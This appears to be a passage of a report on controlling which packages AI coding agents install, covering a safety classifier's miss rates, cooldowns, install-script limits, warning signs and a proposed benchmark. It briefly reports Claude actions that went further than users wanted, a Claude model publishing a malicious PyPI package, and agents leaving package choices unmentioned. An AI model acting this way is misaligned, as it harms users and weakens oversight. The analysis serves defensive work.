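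In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checks every action.

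The classifier can judge whether a user who typed "add login to my web app" would expect the agent to install a login package. It has much less information about the package itself. It doesn't receive what the agent found on the registry page, so it may miss that a version came out two hours ago or has a serious flaw. By default, it also allows the agent to install any package that the manifest already lists. Other rules therefore have to check the packages.

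### Lists, lockfiles and install scripts

A company can enforce an allowlist of approved packages through its own registry, a private service that sits between its developers' computers and public registries such as npm. The same rule then applies to agents and people, and it also covers transitive dependencies. Login-kit would need nine entries on the allowlist, one for itself and eight for the packages it brings in.

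Someone has to check those nine packages before the agent can use them. Until then, the agent may pick an approved package that fits less well, or write the login code itself, which could be riskier than using login-kit. A list that nobody has time to update will make the agent less useful and could make the app less safe.

A lockfile-only install, run with `npm ci` or `pnpm ci`, uses exactly the versions in the lockfile. This suits automated builds because a release published overnight can't enter the product until someone changes the lockfile. The command doesn't evaluate the versions in the file, so a team still has to check them when the agent first adds them.

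A vulnerability check that blocked every version with an advisory would stop a lot of harmless work, since most of the alerts that Zhou and colleagues examined were false alarms. If a fixed release exists, a rule can switch to it instead of blocking the change.

In July 2026, GitHub released npm 12, which no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them (The Hacker News, 2026). It also blocks packages from Git repositories and other web addresses by default. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the limit on scripts also applies when npm would compile part of a package without an explicit script.

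This limit would have stopped the axios attack in March, which relied on an install script. The same method is common on PyPI, which npm's rule doesn't cover. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found that 94.4% of the malicious PyPI packages it examined attacked during installation, and another 4.2% when a program imported them. If installers block more scripts, the share that attack on import will probably grow.

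Some honest packages need an install script, often to compile code for the user's computer. Version 11 of pnpm keeps a project's decisions in a settings file, as Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, explains. For the web app, the file might contain:

```
allowBuilds:
  native-loader: true
  time-units: false
```

The app's owner may never have heard of native-loader, which is two steps below anything the agent asked for. This short list shows that the app contains it and that someone allowed it to run a script. People are much less likely to notice it in the full lockfile.

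### Waiting before installing a new release

Suppose login-kit 4.2.4 comes out this morning. With a release-age delay of three days, the agent installs 4.2.3 instead and loses very little. If 4.2.4 turns out to be malicious, the registry will probably have removed it before the three days end.

William Woodruff argued for such delays in November 2025, after looking at ten prominent supply chain attacks. In eight of them, the attackers had a window of less than a week, according to Andrew Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviews 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026. In several, including the axios incident, the registry removed the malicious versions within hours.

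These samples probably make delays look somewhat more effective than they are, because they consist of well-known attacks and leave out any that nobody has noticed. Delays also won't help much where malware lasts longer, as in the fake Paperclip skills, which stayed malicious for three weeks.

The best length for the waiting period is uncertain. Datadog calls twelve hours "an aggressive lower bound" and a week the usual recommendation. According to the abstract of a talk at an October conference by OpenSSF (2026), an open source security group, nobody had yet based the length on evidence. The speakers planned to estimate it from past malware reports and download counts.

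Default settings now differ from tool to tool, according to JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* and GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026):

| Tool | Default delay |
|---|---|
| npm | None, though a project can set one |
| pnpm 11 | One day |
| Recent versions of Yarn 4 | One day |
| Dependabot | Three days for routine updates, none for security updates |

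Dependabot's delay applies only to pull requests Dependabot opens. If an agent runs `npm install login-kit`, only a delay in npm itself or in the company's registry can protect the project.

The one-day delay in pnpm also doesn't block every new version. According to pnpm's release notes, when no suitable older version is available, pnpm by default installs the new one and adds it to a list of exceptions in the project's settings, which someone can check later. Projects can turn on a stricter mode.

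Defaults matter because few people change them. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* looked at 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, before GitHub introduced the three-day default in July, only 135 (9.2%) had ever set a delay, most often seven days. Security was at least part of the reason in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could identify one, and many of these projects were responding to a warning from an automatic checker. None of the 135 had given up delays altogether, which suggests that the delays cause little trouble.

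### Who finds the malware if everyone waits?

One objection to delays is that they hold back security fixes. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes the debate. In the comments, one reader argues that language models make it easy to work out from a fix which flaw it repairs and how to exploit that flaw, so users need the fix at once. Another replies that attackers don't reach every site on the first day, and that many people could accept a week's delay.

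Most tools make exceptions to the delay for security fixes. Dependabot opens security updates immediately. When pnpm's audit command finds a vulnerable package, it can exempt the fixed version. npm also has a setting for exceptions, and its release notes mention a warning when the delay blocks a security fix. These exceptions work only if someone has published an advisory, so a security fix that the maintainer doesn't announce as one has to wait like any other version.

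Cal Paterson raises a different objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. Waiting to install a new release helps only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. Paterson argues that it is often found because someone installed the release straight away and got hacked, so everyone who waits benefits from other people's misfortune. If everyone waited, nobody would install the release early and expose the malware this way.

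Woodruff replies that security companies find much of the malware, because they make money by scanning new releases quickly. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI gives this some support, since it apparently ran only on security companies' systems and was gone within the hour. But this is one case, and better-hidden malware might have taken longer to find.

Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry holds each release for a while before distributing it. The Linux distribution Debian makes packages wait at least two to ten days before they enter its "testing" version. A queue protects everyone without users having to configure anything, and the registry could notify maintainers of releases they hadn't made. But developers would also have to wait to use their own releases, and urgent fixes would need a faster route with its own careful checks. Woodruff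 agrees that a queue would be better than delays, but doubts that registries can easily take away instant publishing now that people expect it.

npm has taken a smaller step. It now scans packages for malware when a maintainer publishes them, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026).

Even a long delay does not protect against accidental flaws, which can sit in a package for years before anyone notices them. The agents on GitHub also often chose versions that were too old rather than too new.

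### Warning signs in a package

Delays and advisories work best for versions that somebody else has already examined. For other packages, a gate can look for signs that something may be wrong. Schmid, Gaspar and colleagues (2026), in *Software Supply Chain Smells*, describe nine, which they developed with engineers at Swedish companies. ("Smell" is programmers' slang for a hint of a deeper problem.)

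| Warning sign | Why it matters | A possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| No link to source code | Nobody outside can inspect the source | The package is proprietary |
| The link doesn't work | Inspection is impossible, and the link may be a fake | The developers moved the code |
| The released version is missing from the source repository | Nobody can tell which code went into it | Careless release habits |
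| Deprecated | New flaws may stay unfixed | The package still works well enough |
| The source is a copy of another project | Someone may have added malicious code | The copy adds a feature |
| No signature | It is harder to confirm who released it | The registry has poor support for signing |
| Invalid signature | Someone may have altered the package | An expired certificate |
| It installs a dependency under another name | The name hides what the package really uses | It needs two versions of one library |
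| No provenance record | Nobody can confirm how it was built | The developers haven't set it up |

Each sign has innocent explanations, so blocking a package because of a single sign would often be wrong. About half of the popular npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's sample had no signed provenance. If people had to approve every one of them, they would soon get into the habit of clicking "yes".

The researchers also built a tool, Dirty-Waters, that looks for the signs automatically. They tried it on the dependencies of 50 heavily used packages from npm, the JavaScript registry, and 50 from Maven Central, the Java registry. Most of the signs were rare in npm, but Maven Central had many packages with missing signatures or source code that was hard to trace. A warning that is useful in JavaScript could therefore appear too often to be useful in Java.

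The researchers interviewed 11 senior engineers, who found the warning signs useful and asked for more information about how healthy a project is and who maintains it. Such information can help people notice an attack. In one past case, developers became suspicious of a new release of ctx, a Python package, because its linked source repository hadn't changed for years. Schmid and colleagues caution that a package with no warning signs isn't necessarily safe, since most of the signs are based on information about the package, not its code.

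Warning signs could also make a permission prompt easier to answer. Instead of showing only the command, it might show this (the details are invented):

```
login-kit 4.2.3 would add 9 packages.
  native-loader 1.3.0   source link is broken
                        wants to run an install script
  other 8 packages      no warning signs, all over 7 days old
Allow native-loader?
```

A user who reads this knows which of the nine packages needs attention and why. They may still not know whether to approve, but they or the agent could find out what happened to native-loader's source code.

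### How many questions to ask

In the GitHub data, Singla and colleagues found 37,574 package versions that agents had added or updated to, of which 924 had a known vulnerability. A person who had to approve every version would answer about 41 prompts for each vulnerable one, and a good rule could make many of those prompts unnecessary.

A fixed release was already available for 86.58% of the 924 vulnerable versions, or about 800. If a rule switched to the fixed release in those cases, roughly 124 vulnerable versions would remain. A gate that prompted people only about these would do so once per 303 versions. If the team still required approval for every version, people would have to answer 303 prompts to find one vulnerable version, and they would probably pay even less attention than before.

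The rule shouldn't make all 800 changes by itself, though, because some fixes require a major upgrade, which may break the program. Of the 924 versions, 340 needed a major upgrade, 539 needed a smaller one, and 45 didn't fit either group. These figures include versions whose fix wasn't out yet when the pull request opened, so it isn't possible to say exactly how many a rule could have fixed with a small upgrade. It would have been at least 415 (if all 124 versions without an available fix belonged to the small-upgrade group) and at most 539. That leaves between 385 and 509 for a person:

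| Policy | Questions for a person | Versions per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every version | 37,574 | 1 |
| Ask about every vulnerable version | 924 | 41 |
| Use a fixed release wherever one exists, and ask about the rest | 124 | 303 |
| Make only the smaller upgrades automatically, and ask about the rest | 385 to 509 | 74 to 98 |

The last policy seems the most sensible. Approving all 37,574 versions at ten seconds per prompt would take about 104 hours, and ten seconds isn't long enough to learn much about a package. Spending five minutes on each of 509 difficult cases would take only about 42 hours.

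Even small upgrades sometimes break things, so the rule should run the project's tests afterwards. It would also miss flaws that nobody had reported when the agent chose the version. A fully patched package can still be wrong for the project or unnecessary.

### Gates that protect and gates that inform

The rule in this example would make the app safer without notifying its owner. If it replaced token-sign 6.0.2 with a fixed release, the lockfile would show the new version but would not record that the old one had a vulnerability or that a rule had made the change. An owner who saw no warnings might think the agent always chose well.

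Some measures inform people without blocking anything. For example, an owner could learn from a weekly list of new packages that the app now uses login-kit and that nobody has agreed to look after it. A permission prompt is supposed to both inform people and let them block a package. If people approve it by habit, it does neither, and it can make the records misleading too. "Approved by: Dana" in a choice record looks like evidence that Dana considered the package, but Dana may only have clicked a button.

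A team could get more from human approval and automatic rules by using them for different decisions. Rules can handle whatever they can check reliably, such as a version's age or whether an advisory has a fix, and then add a line to the pull request about what they changed. That leaves people to decide what can't be automated, such as whether passwords may leave the company's server and who will install login-kit's updates.

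The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed seem to want something similar. When asked what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half mentioned limits on what an agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions. Only 20% said they currently log or audit what their agents do.

### Testing safety and usefulness together

An agent that never added a package would pass every check so far, but it would also fail at many tasks. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, by some of the researchers behind the GitHub data, proposes a test that would catch both kinds of failure. DepDec-Bench would give an agent a fixed copy of a real project and a task. There would be four types of task:

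| Task type | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable package is already there | Use it | Add another package or rewrite the feature |
| The project needs something new | Add an approved package | Write risky code from scratch, or add a package that isn't allowed |
| A new package is possible but unnecessary | Use the project's own code or the standard library | Add the package anyway |
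| The task requires a version change | Choose a version with no known vulnerability | Choose a vulnerable or banned version |

In one example, an agent has to repair the code that reads dates in a Python project. The project already has dateutil, a package that can read dates, so an agent that adds a second date package fails, even if its code works. In another example, the agent has to check digital signatures on incoming messages. It should use an approved cryptography package, because cryptography code written from scratch is easy to get wrong.

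The benchmark would run the project's tests and then take five more measurements:

- whether the agent used a suitable package that was already there
- whether it added packages that it didn't need
- whether its choices followed the rules about allowed packages
- whether it avoided versions with vulnerabilities that were public at the time
- how large an upgrade it would take to repair a bad choice

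For the first measurement, mentioning the package isn't enough. The program has to load it while the tests run.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* proposes giving agents each task in two versions, one with the project's rules about packages and one without. The benchmark would score the agent's choices against those rules in both versions. Comparing the scores would show whether an agent makes poor choices even when it knows the rules or only when nobody has told it. The version without rules could be unfair. Any competent programmer should know not to invent their own cryptography, but an agent can't guess which packages a particular company has approved. The paper acknowledges that some of its tasks may have no single right answer.

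A benchmark like this could also measure the tradeoffs of a gate. For example, researchers could run the same agent with and without a seven-day delay, then count how many more tasks it failed and how many vulnerable versions it avoided with the delay. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison or any DepDec-Bench scores.

The proposed measurements also don't cover what the user learns. An agent could choose a safe, approved package, never mention it, and still get a perfect score. A simple way to test for this would be to add Lulla and Zhang's measure of completeness, which is the share of new packages that the agent names in its message.
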